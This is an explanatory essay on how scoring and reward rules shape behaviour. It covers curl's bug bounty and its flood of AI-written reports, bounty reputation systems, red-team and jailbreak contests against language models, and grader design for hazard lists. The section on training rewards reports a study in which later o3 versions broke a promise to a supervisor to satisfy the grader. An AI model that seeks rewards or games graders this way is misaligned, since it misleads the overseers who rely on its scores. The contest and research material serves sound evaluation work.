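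One such bounty covered curl, a program for transferring data. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, says in *The pressure* that curl has about thirty billion installations. The bounty began in April 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. For years, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability, but the share fell below 5% in 2025 as the number of AI-written reports surged.

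At $1,150 per vulnerability, a report with a 5% chance of confirmation was worth about $57 to its author, a good return for a few minutes' work with a chatbot. The maintainers had to read more than twenty reports to find one vulnerability, up from six or seven.

People suggested charging a small fee for each report. Stenberg preferred to drop the bounty, because international payments are a burden and a fee would put off some people with real findings. The fee would have to be about $57 to discourage reports with less than a 5% chance of confirmation, and people with real findings would have to pay it too, which supports his view.

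Curl stopped paying for bug reports at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's new policy, which said the bounty gave people "too strong incentives" to make up problems. At first the flood of reports stopped. But the project had also moved its reporting from the bounty platform HackerOne to GitHub, which Stenberg acknowledged might be part of the reason.

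In March the curl project returned to HackerOne, still without rewards. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports now arrive at about double the 2025 rate and that 15–16% are confirmed vulnerabilities. Almost every report now involves AI, and most are very good. So AI use did not make the 2025 flood of bad reports unavoidable, and ending payment did not keep the volume down.

The maintainers' workload still grew. They now received about 200 reports for every 100 they had received in 2025. About thirty of those 200 described vulnerabilities, compared with at most five of the earlier 100, so the number that did not rose from at least 95 to about 170, although more of these described ordinary bugs worth fixing. Stenberg later wrote that he was spending almost all his days on the reports and might have to cut his hours.

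We can't tell how much of the improvement came from ending payment, because the tools were getting better at the same time. Bugcrowd, a platform that hosts paid bounties, offers a rough comparison. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, its submissions more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false positives or low-quality AI findings. That suggests payment still attracted bad reports after the tools improved, though Bugcrowd's clients differ from curl in many ways. Curl's reports surged before its bounty ended, but other open-source projects that paid through HackerOne, such as Ruby and Rails, saw little change, so payment alone doesn't explain the surge.

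The problem also predates AI-written reports. According to HackerOne's *Introducing Reputation*, a post updated in 2015, Facebook received over 20 invalid reports for each valid one, which is about as bad as curl's worst year. Language models have since made weak reports easier to write.

Stenberg also describes reporters who "try too hard to twist whatever they find" into a critical vulnerability. Severity weighting would encourage this exaggeration. Every curl vulnerability found in the last few years has turned out to be low or medium severity, and the last one rated high dates from October 2023.

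### Rankings that add up points

Bounty platforms also rank the people who send reports, and a high rank can bring invitations to private bounties. Under the system described in HackerOne's *Reputation*, a reporter starts with 100 points, gains 7 for an accepted report, loses 5 for one marked "not applicable" and loses 10 for spam. By the formula above, a reporter can expect to gain points from a report only if its chance of being accepted is above 42% when a bad report would count as not applicable (5/12), or above 59% when it would count as spam (10/17).

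In practice the threshold can be far lower, because a producer loses no points for a report that the organisation closes as "informative". A report with a 10% chance of being accepted, an 80% chance of being closed as informative and a 10% chance of being closed as not applicable earns 0.2 points on average, so it is worth sending.

These penalties applied while curl paid its bounty through HackerOne, and Stenberg found them insufficient. One likely reason is that people risk points to win money. HackerOne limits how many reports people can send when their reputation drops, but a score can't fall below zero, and someone who cares only about the money may not mind a low rank.

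Intigriti, another platform, decided against penalties. Under the rules in its *Leaderboard, reputation and streak*, points never fall for an invalid report, so anyone who cares only about rank has an incentive to submit everything. Intigriti also publishes each person's share of valid reports, which organisations can check before inviting someone. But that share counts informative reports as valid, and the ranking uses only points.

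The number of points depends on severity, both at Intigriti and in HackenProof's *Points Guide*.

| Severity | Intigriti | HackenProof |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 10 |
| Medium | 20 | 30 |
| High | 25 | 50 |
| Critical | 40 | 100 |

On Intigriti, getting a low-severity report accepted as medium quadruples its points, while getting a medium accepted as high raises them by only a quarter. Producers therefore gain most by exaggerating their least important findings. On HackenProof, the biggest gain in points comes from getting a high-severity report accepted as critical, and a mistake there would take the most attention away from other work.

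Long before AI tools arrived, HackerOne's *Expanding Reputation* conceded that the points total "occasionally obscured quality over quantity" and introduced an average called Signal, the mean number of points per report. HackerOne calculates Signal only for people with more than three closed reports, so nobody can score highly with a single lucky report. Someone with four excellent reports still has good reason to stop there, unless the total also matters to them.

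Organisations can use Signal as an entry requirement. Node.js, a widely used open-source project, began requiring a score of at least 1 after it received over 30 reports in a month. If a person's reports are all either accepted (+7) or not applicable (−5), an average of 1 means half were accepted. People with no record yet can still send a limited number of reports.

However, Signal leaves out duplicates, reports marked informative and reports that their authors withdraw, according to HackerOne's guide. The effect is large for XBOW, an AI tool that finds vulnerabilities and reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking in 2025. *The Road to Top 1* gives the outcomes of most of XBOW's roughly 1,060 reports.

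| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Accepted but not resolved | 303 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

Organisations had accepted 433 of the 886 reports they had assessed, or 49%. XBOW claims on its page that programme owners confirmed every submission, but these figures contradict that. Yet if all the accepted reports counted towards Signal, XBOW's average would be at least 6.1 out of 7, because the calculation would exclude the 417 duplicates and informative reports. It would also exclude most of the 36 "not applicable" reports, since XBOW's own staff withdrew them. Because people can remove their mistakes from the average by withdrawing them in time, Signal mainly measures how careful they are to do so.

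XBOW ran automatic checks on each finding, for example by opening a web page to see whether an attack worked. Its security team then reviewed reports before submitting them, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools requires. Its advantage in the ranking came largely from being able to scan thousands of web applications at once and choose the most promising. Its 433 accepted reports are an achievement, but we can't tell from the total whether they came from exceptional skill or from searching more places.

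Critics quoted by CyberScoop called XBOW's findings "surface material" and objected to comparing a company's tool with individual people. XBOW's head disputed the criticism of the findings. In August 2025, HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* announced separate rankings for individuals and for AI-powered groups. Separate rankings make each comparison fairer, but both still reward volume.

### Red-team contests

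Organisers of red-team contests have tried many of the same rules, and at one event they changed them halfway through. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and had to show that its behaviour contradicted its published documentation. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that participants filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prizes.

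AI Village's *Rubric* lists "being swamped with submissions" among the organisers' main concerns. Many early reports contained a single prompt that made the model misbehave once, which proves little about a model whose answers vary. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* points out that a model that behaves well 99% of the time will fail about once in 100 tries.

After half a day of judging, the organisers raised the prize for a systematic flaw to $500 and added a $50 prize for a single interesting prompt. They then judged the reports again and paid more than 20 bounties. Most went to jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, so the organisers barred jailbreaks from the $50 tier. McGregor and colleagues write that the small prize had "opened the floodgates" to jailbreaks that people could mass-produce.

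This was predictable from the sizes of the two prizes. If a jailbreak takes ten minutes and a systematic demonstration three hours, the small prize pays $300 an hour and the large one $167. To make the large prize more attractive, the organisers would have had to raise it above $900, cut the small one below $28 or limit how many small prizes one person could win.

The small prize also had a benefit: McGregor and colleagues believe that early prizes kept one participant, a security engineer, from giving up. He began with single jailbreaks and was annoyed when the judges rejected them. He won some $50 prizes, then complained again when the rules changed, but went on to build systematic demonstrations. He won $2,350 in total, including $2,000 from two $500 prizes and a bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues recommend keeping a small reward for single examples, with limits.

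In 2025 OpenAI ran a contest to find flaws in its open model gpt-oss-20b, with ten prizes of $50,000. A participant's copy of the rules, OpenAI's *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (2025), limits each team to five findings. Judges scored each finding from 0 to 10 for severity, breadth of harm, novelty, reproducibility and method.

Because each team could submit only five findings, it gained nothing by writing fifty variants of the same jailbreak. Whether a team should have submitted all five depends on how the judges combined the scores. If its findings scored 40, 35, 30, 15 and 10 out of 50, submitting all five would give the highest total, but submitting only the first would give the highest average.

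Two of the five criteria, severity and breadth, measure the size of the harm, which encourages teams to exaggerate it. A finding needed to affect millions of people to score 5 for breadth and billions to score 10, and for many chatbot flaws nobody can check such a claim. Reproducibility limits the reward for lucky finds, because a flaw that appeared once in 392 attempts would score poorly unless the team could make it happen again. It does much less to stop exaggeration, since a team can reproduce a minor flaw perfectly and still overstate its consequences.

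In a contest by the AI security company Gray Swan, participants could score only once for each combination of model and target behaviour. This coverage rule removed the reward for repeats, but the best strategy was to find the easiest way to trigger each behaviour and move on, especially as speed broke ties. GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* did not penalise failed attempts and used the success rate only to break ties, so participants had little reason to hold back an attempt that might work.

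A contest can also discourage lucky guesses by requiring each entry to pass several tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all five forbidden biology questions. A prompt with an independent 20% chance of working on each question has about one chance in 3,000 of working on all five, while a prompt with a 90% chance per question has a 59% chance. A participant therefore does better by improving one prompt than by trying hundreds of weak ones. However, participants may not report a prompt that defeats the safeguards on only one question, although the rules allow smaller awards for partial wins.

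None of these rules guarantees useful results. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*, the DEF CON organisers concluded that their first event, in which people attacked models to reach set goals, had not uncovered unknown flaws. The second event, which was more open, did, but the format of the findings from both events made them hard for developers to use on a large scale. For the third event, the organisers therefore decided to pay people for finding gaps and errors in the tests that developers already run.

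### Scores as training rewards

A score used in training can change a model's behaviour even if the model has no information about the scoring rule. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same request, and a program called a grader scores them. Training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Any feature those answers share will tend to become more common, whether or not the developer meant to reward it.

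With a total score, that feature is length. Suppose a model writes four hazard lists for the ward robot.

| Items in the list | Average rating | Total score | Difference from the group's mean total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 40 | −24 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 60 | −4 |
| 30 | 2.5 | 75 | +11 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 80 | +16 |

Many training methods use the last column to decide how strongly to encourage or discourage each answer. Here they would encourage the 40-item list most, even though its items are on average half as good as the shortest list's. The next round of lists would tend to be longer, and this could continue until extra items stopped adding points or the model reached its output limit.

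Rewarding only the best of several attempts encourages a model to take risks. Suppose it makes ten independent attempts to find a serious hazard. If training raises the chance of success per attempt from 5% to 10%, the chance of at least one success rises from 40% to 65%. If training raises the chance per attempt from 50% to 55%, the chance of at least one success rises only from 99.9% to 99.97%. Scoring the total number of successes would reward both improvements equally, because each adds half a success on average. By contrast, scoring only the best attempt gives the model a strong incentive to find hazards it rarely finds, and almost none to become more reliable at finding the others. This is a poor fit for a hospital that will run the model once, though it suits a developer who will always run it ten times.

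A diversity bonus rewards items for being different from each other, and its effect depends on how the grader combines it with quality. Suppose a list includes a meteorite strike, an invalid item with a quality rating of 0, and any new item earns a bonus of 2. If the grader adds the two numbers, the meteorite strike earns 2 points, and the model can collect more by inventing other absurd hazards. If the grader multiplies them, the meteorite strike earns nothing. Multiplying also gives repeats nothing if their bonus is 0, but the model can still pad its list with them without losing points.

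Besides teaching a model to write long lists, training may teach it the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and supplying that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as a model whose goal is to do the task whenever the grader rewards good work.

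To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one experiment, one set described company leaders who preferred honesty and a grader that rewarded finishing the task. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If each copy did what the grader in its documents rewarded, the model was reward-seeking.

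This test was applied to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run meant to improve capability, with no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a separate set of 14 coding tests, beliefs about the grader's preferred programming style also influenced later versions more, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. When the documents did not involve the grader, beliefs about what users or company leaders preferred had about the same influence on earlier and later versions, which is good evidence that the later versions had not simply become easier to influence. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b,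 to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Højmark and colleagues did not study hazard lists, and the versions of o3 they tested lacked the safety training that a released model would normally get. But a model with the same reward-seeking tendency would write a long list if it predicted that the judge counted items, and a short one if it predicted that the judge averaged their ratings. Its score would partly measure how well it had predicted the scoring rule, and an engineer could receive a list that omitted a hazard because the model predicted a low rating for it.

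An evaluator could check for this by training two copies of a model on documents that describe opposite scoring rules, then asking both to analyse the ward robot. Stating the rule in the prompt would be easier but less reliable, because models sometimes treat such a statement as a test. GPT-5.5 did this when Højmark and colleagues described conflicting preferences in its prompt, and it chose the style that users preferred.

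## Which rule suits which purpose?

Suppose three generators analyse the ward robot, and raters score each item from 0 (invalid) to 5 (serious and plausible). The evaluator uses narrower categories than the six in earlier examples.

- List A has six items, rated 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2, in four categories.
- List B has ten items, three rated 3 and seven rated 2, each in its own category.
- List C has forty items in five categories. Two are rated 5, one is rated 4 and five are rated 3. Another twenty, all rated 1, restate just two minor hazards, and the last twelve are invalid.

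| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 21 | 23 | 49 | C |
| Average score | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | A |
| Best-of-3 score | 4.3 | 3.0 | 4.7 | C |
| Coverage | 4 | 10 | 5 | B |
| Expected best of six random items | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 | A |
| Total after merging, minus 1 per invalid item | 21 | 23 | 19 | B |

Each list ranks first under two rules. List C has the highest total because its eight best items score 29 points and its twenty restatements add 20 more. Its average is the lowest because those 49 points are divided by forty items. List A has a higher average because few of its items are weak.

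List C wins again on best-of-3, because (5 + 5 + 4) / 3 is slightly more than List A's (5 + 4 + 4) / 3. The difference is one extra hazard rated 5, and List C has forty items to List A's six, so it had more chances to include one. Comparing the best item in random samples of six removes that advantage. List A has only six items, so its best is always a 5. A sample from List B contains at least one of its three items rated 3 in 29 draws out of 30, so its average best rating is 2.97. For List C, the best item is a 5 in 28% of draws, a 4 in 11%, a 3 in 37% and a 1 in nearly all the rest, so the average is 3.2.

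List B's lead in coverage doesn't come from its length, because any six of its items cover six categories, more than either of the other lists covers with all its items. But none of its items is rated above 3, so a safety officer who chose it for its coverage would not learn about the most serious hazards.

In the last row, merging turns the twenty restatements into two items and cuts List C's total from 49 to 31, which is still the highest. The penalty then subtracts 12 points and puts C last. With a penalty of c points per invalid item, C scores 31 − 12c and stays ahead of B as long as c is below two thirds of a point. If an engineer reads an item in two minutes and values a real hazard at an hour of her time, the previous section's formula gives a penalty of about 0.1, because C's distinct hazards earn about 3 points each. C would then score about 30, or 28 if its eighteen surplus restatements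 carried the same penalty, so she should prefer List C despite the padding.

### People against language models

Comparisons of people and language models on the Alternate Uses Task show how much the scoring rule can matter. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) is the newest comparison to score both all answers and the best few. In it, 81 psychology students had three minutes per object to think of original uses for a shoe and a fork, and GPT-4o got the same instructions in 81 separate chats. The researchers then split the students into a less creative and a more creative half by their average ratings. The last row below is an estimate that multiplies the number of answers by the average rating.

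| | Less creative half | GPT-4o | More creative half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 12.2 | 43.8 | 19.1 |
| Average rating | 1.97 | 1.99 | 2.11 |
| Best three answers | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.59 |
| Approximate total | 24 | 87 | 40 |

GPT-4o scores between the more creative and less creative halves of the students on both the average and the best three, but its total is more than double that of the more creative half. Its lead over the less creative half is 0.02 on the average and 0.25 on the best three. The second lead is larger partly because GPT-4o's best three are chosen from over three times as many answers.

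Its place between the two halves is weak evidence about creativity. The same ratings were used to split the students into those halves, so any generator close to the students' overall average would probably have landed between them. The ratings also barely distinguished ordinary answers, since every student in the less creative half scored exactly 2.00 on their best three answers.

In an experiment by Carolus, Koch and Feng (2025), *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, comparing people with chatbots by their average answer and by their best answer led to different conclusions. Fifty people had 30 seconds per object and were told to put quality before quantity. Another fifty had two minutes and were told that quality and quantity both mattered. Chatbots from early 2024 had the higher average in both conditions. Their best answers were also better in the 30-second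 condition, but the difference was not statistically significant in the two-minute condition. The number of answers predicted the quality of the best answer but not the average, as the arithmetic of best-of-k scores suggests.

The experiment changed the time limit and the instructions together, so we can't tell which helped people catch up. Agreement between the raters was also low (0.41, where 1 is perfect), which makes a real difference harder to detect. But an automatic measure of how far each answer was from the object's usual meaning gave the same pattern.

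*Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026), a review, finds that models tend to win comparisons of averages and people tend to win comparisons of peaks. It recommends reporting both, along with the number of answers. This is good advice, but some comparisons of peaks are unfair to the models. In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026), the top half of 100,000 people had a higher average score than any model on a test that asks for ten unrelated nouns. The researchers selected the top half of the people but did not select among the models' outputs. A fair comparison of peaks would use the top half of the people and the top half of each model's outputs.

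Model rankings also depend on the scoring rule. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to suggest uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. An automatic scorer rated every idea from 1 to 5.

| Model | Ideas per list | Average rating | Approximate total | Lists in the top 1% by average |
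|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.7 | 4.06 | 55 | 35 |
| GPT 5.2 | 157.5 | 3.63 | 570 | not given |
| Grok 4.1 | 22.8 | 3.72 | 85 | 66 |

Gemini has the best average, GPT 5.2 has about ten times Gemini's total, and Grok wrote more than half of the exceptional lists. Someone who will run a model once should choose Gemini, but someone who will run it many times and keep the best list has good reason to choose Grok.

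An evaluator who cares about range also has to measure it separately from quality, because a high rating for a model's list is poor evidence that it covers new ground. Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, matched 481 lists that people had written with lists of the same length from GPT-5-mini, and measured how far each list was from the common clusters of ideas. People's lists were further away, and those furthest away tended to get higher originality scores (a standardised slope of 0.45). For the model's lists the slope was slightly negative, at −0.11.

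### A procedure for each purpose

The table gives a suggested procedure for each of the four purposes in the first section. The numbers are starting points, since nobody has tested these procedures as a whole on hazard lists.

| Purpose | Number of items | Merging | Main score | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare generators | Exactly ten each | Before scoring; repeats earn 0 | Sum of the ten ratings, with best-of-3 beside it | Set in advance, reported separately |
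| Find the worst failure | No cap | Before the final ratings | The worst hazard (k = 1), after a second rating | Used to vary the shortlist |
| Check completeness | No cap | Across all lists, after removing invalid items | Share of categories and of known hazards found; no k | Set by experts, in a wide and a narrow version |
| Train a model | At most ten | Before the reward; repeats earn 0 | Sum of the ratings, minus a small penalty per invalid item; no best-of-k | Kept out of the reward, used as a check |

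### Comparing generators

If every list has ten places, the total is ten times the average, so both rules rank the lists in the same order. Invalid items, repeats and empty places all earn 0, and the evaluator doesn't replace them. Filling an empty place with a useful but modest hazard therefore raises the score, whereas it could lower an average taken over only the items listed.

Best-of-3 scoring also needs to count missing items as 0 when a list has fewer than three. *Effects of an open-label placebo on divergent thinking performance* instead averages the available answers when a person gives fewer than three. Under that rule, a list with a single item rated 5 would score 5.0, higher than List A's 4.3. Counting the two missing items as 0 lowers its score to 1.7. Three is a reasonable k for lists of ten because the psychological studies that support it used lists of about eight answers.

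A cap on the number of items encourages generators to pack several hazards into one item. The prompt should therefore ask for one hazard per item and set a word limit. The word limit also helps when scorers favour long answers. In Haase and colleagues' study, the length of an idea correlated 0.35 with its originality score, though Gemini still came first after a correction for length.

Stating the number of items in the prompt is better than cutting long lists down afterwards. Huang and colleagues describe one study that limited the model in advance to the number of answers people gave, and another that let it write exhaustively and then sampled from its answers. The model's advantage was several times larger in the second study. The two studies also differed in their tasks and scoring, so the contrast is only suggestive, but a prompt that asks for ten items makes sampling unnecessary.

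Each generator should analyse at least ten systems, several times each. In Haase and colleagues' study, GPT 5.1 gave an average of 216 ideas per list from the same baseline prompt, with a standard deviation of 132. Chance differences between such runs accounted for 34% of the variation in length and 11% of the variation in originality. Fixing the number of items removes the variation in length but not the variation in originality.

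The evaluator should report the validity rate, the distinct count and coverage beside the score, along with the prompt, the judge and how well the judge agrees with engineers. The evaluator should also report the criterion, because it can change which ideas rate higher. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity in Humans* (2026), raters found models' ideas more original and useful than people's, but people's ideas more feasible.

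To show uncertainty, the evaluator can resample the systems. Suppose model X's score minus model Y's on ten systems, in points per item, is 0.9, 0.4, −0.3, 1.2, 0.1, 0.7, −0.6, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, an average lead of 0.4. The steps are:

1. Draw ten systems at random from the ten, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the average lead for that draw.
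3. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The range here is about 0.1 to 0.7, so X is probably better. With only ten systems, this method makes the range slightly too narrow. The usual formula for small samples gives 0.0 to 0.8, which is a good reason to test more systems before concluding that X is better.

Resampling single items would be a mistake because items in the same list are related, and it would also distort best-of-k scores. If an evaluator redraws List A's six items with replacement, a third of the resampled lists will miss the item rated 5, and none can contain anything better. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) handles a similar problem by drawing people first and then one answer from each person. For hazard lists, the evaluator can draw systems first and then whole runs within each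 system.

The resulting range reflects only the variation that the evaluator redraws. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared answers from 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They redrew the model that represented each company 1,000 times, and in every draw, answers from different companies became more alike. This is good evidence that the trend doesn't depend on a few models. But each model answered each prompt only once, so the range can't measure how much a second run would have changed the result.

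### Finding the worst failure

Here the evaluator wants as many items as she can process, from several models and prompts. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) makes the same argument for new products, since models can produce hundreds of candidates with little effort.

Suppose the search yields 400 items. An LLM judge can rate them all, and engineers can then read the twenty highest-rated distinct hazards. Taking the top few from each category stops twenty versions of a collision from filling the shortlist. A second group of engineers should then rate the finalists to correct for ratings that were high by chance.

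The judge may have put a fatal hazard among the other 380 items, so the engineers should also read a random sample of those. If they read 60 and find nothing serious, the 380 could still include as many as 17 serious items (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The report should give the number of items searched, the number people read and this limit.

Resampling can also show whether the search was long enough. Suppose the worst hazard came up in only one of ten runs. If the evaluator repeatedly draws sets of ten runs at random with replacement, about 35% of the sets will leave that run out, so another search of the same size might well have missed the hazard. Other equally rare hazards may still be missing, so more runs would be worthwhile. Haase and colleagues recommend at least 50 runs to see how often a model produces exceptional lists.

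### Checking completeness

A safety officer who wants to know what is missing should pool lists from several models, methods and people. Patel and colleagues' results suggest that adding models from other companies helps less than it used to. The average distance between answers from different companies' models on the Alternate Uses Task fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 over three years, although more uniform formatting could explain part of the drop. In Moon and colleagues' study, people's lists included ideas missing from the combined lists of 66 models. Both findings concern household objects, but they support including nurses and engineers in the search.

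No k is suitable here, because the officer also needs to know about hazards outside the top few. She should get the share of expert-set categories that the pooled list covers and the share of planted or previously recorded hazards that it includes. The evaluator should also name the empty categories, since "nothing on theft" is easier to act on than "83% coverage". The report can include an estimate of the total number of hazards, based on the overlap between lists, as a probable minimum.

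Sampling the lists with replacement works badly for this purpose. Ten draws from ten lists include only about 6.5 different lists on average, so they nearly always contain fewer hazards than the full pool. The evaluator can instead leave out one list at a time and count the hazards that disappear. If removing one of ten lists loses three hazards on average, an eleventh list from a similar source would probably add about three more. If removing the nurse's list loses eight, the officer should talk to another nurse.

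### Training a model

During training, the model should be allowed to leave places empty. The threshold formula in the previous section can set the penalty for invalid items. The severity ratings should come from a separate judge.

Coverage is more useful as a check than as part of the reward, where it would encourage vague items. At regular intervals, the developer should have engineers rate new lists for systems the model never saw in training, and plot their ratings beside the reward. If the reward keeps rising while the engineers' ratings stay level, the model is probably learning to raise the judge's scores without improving its lists. The developer should also plot the distinct count, words per item and coverage, because Moon and colleagues' findings suggest that well-rated lists can stay narrow.

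Resampling the test systems shows how much the engineers' ratings might change with different systems. It can't show how another training run would turn out, so a developer who wants to claim that one reward works better than another should train at least a few models with each.

### Do caps throw away the item that matters most?

A cap of ten items is unsuitable when the purpose is to search for hazards. The strongest objection to caps is that a rare, fatal hazard may be item 43, which the cap would remove. Suppose one item in 200 from a certain model describes a fatal overdose that nobody else has thought of. A list of ten independent items has a 5% chance of including it, while a list of 400 has an 87% chance.

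But the cap applies only when comparing generators. An evaluator can compare models by asking each for a fresh list of ten, then let all of them write as much as she can process for the hospital. Anything serious in the longer lists goes to the engineers, regardless of how the model that produced it scored in the comparison. It should not raise that model's score, because a model with 400 tries would then get credit for searching more. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same distinction between searching and comparing in red teaming.

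This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a comparison on ten items may pick the wrong model for a search of 400. In Haase and colleagues' study, Grok came third on average but wrote the most exceptional lists. If the hospital is choosing a model for long searches, the evaluator should count the distinct serious hazards each candidate finds in 400 items. A comparison at this length is still fair, provided every candidate lists the same number of items.

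With ten systems and two models, the larger comparison would produce 8,000 items, which would take an engineer about 267 hours to read at two minutes each. An LLM judge can reduce this time by choosing which items engineers read, provided that they also check a random sample of the items it rejects from each model. If that is still too much work, the evaluator can use the ten-item comparison, but she should describe the winner as the better model for short lists.
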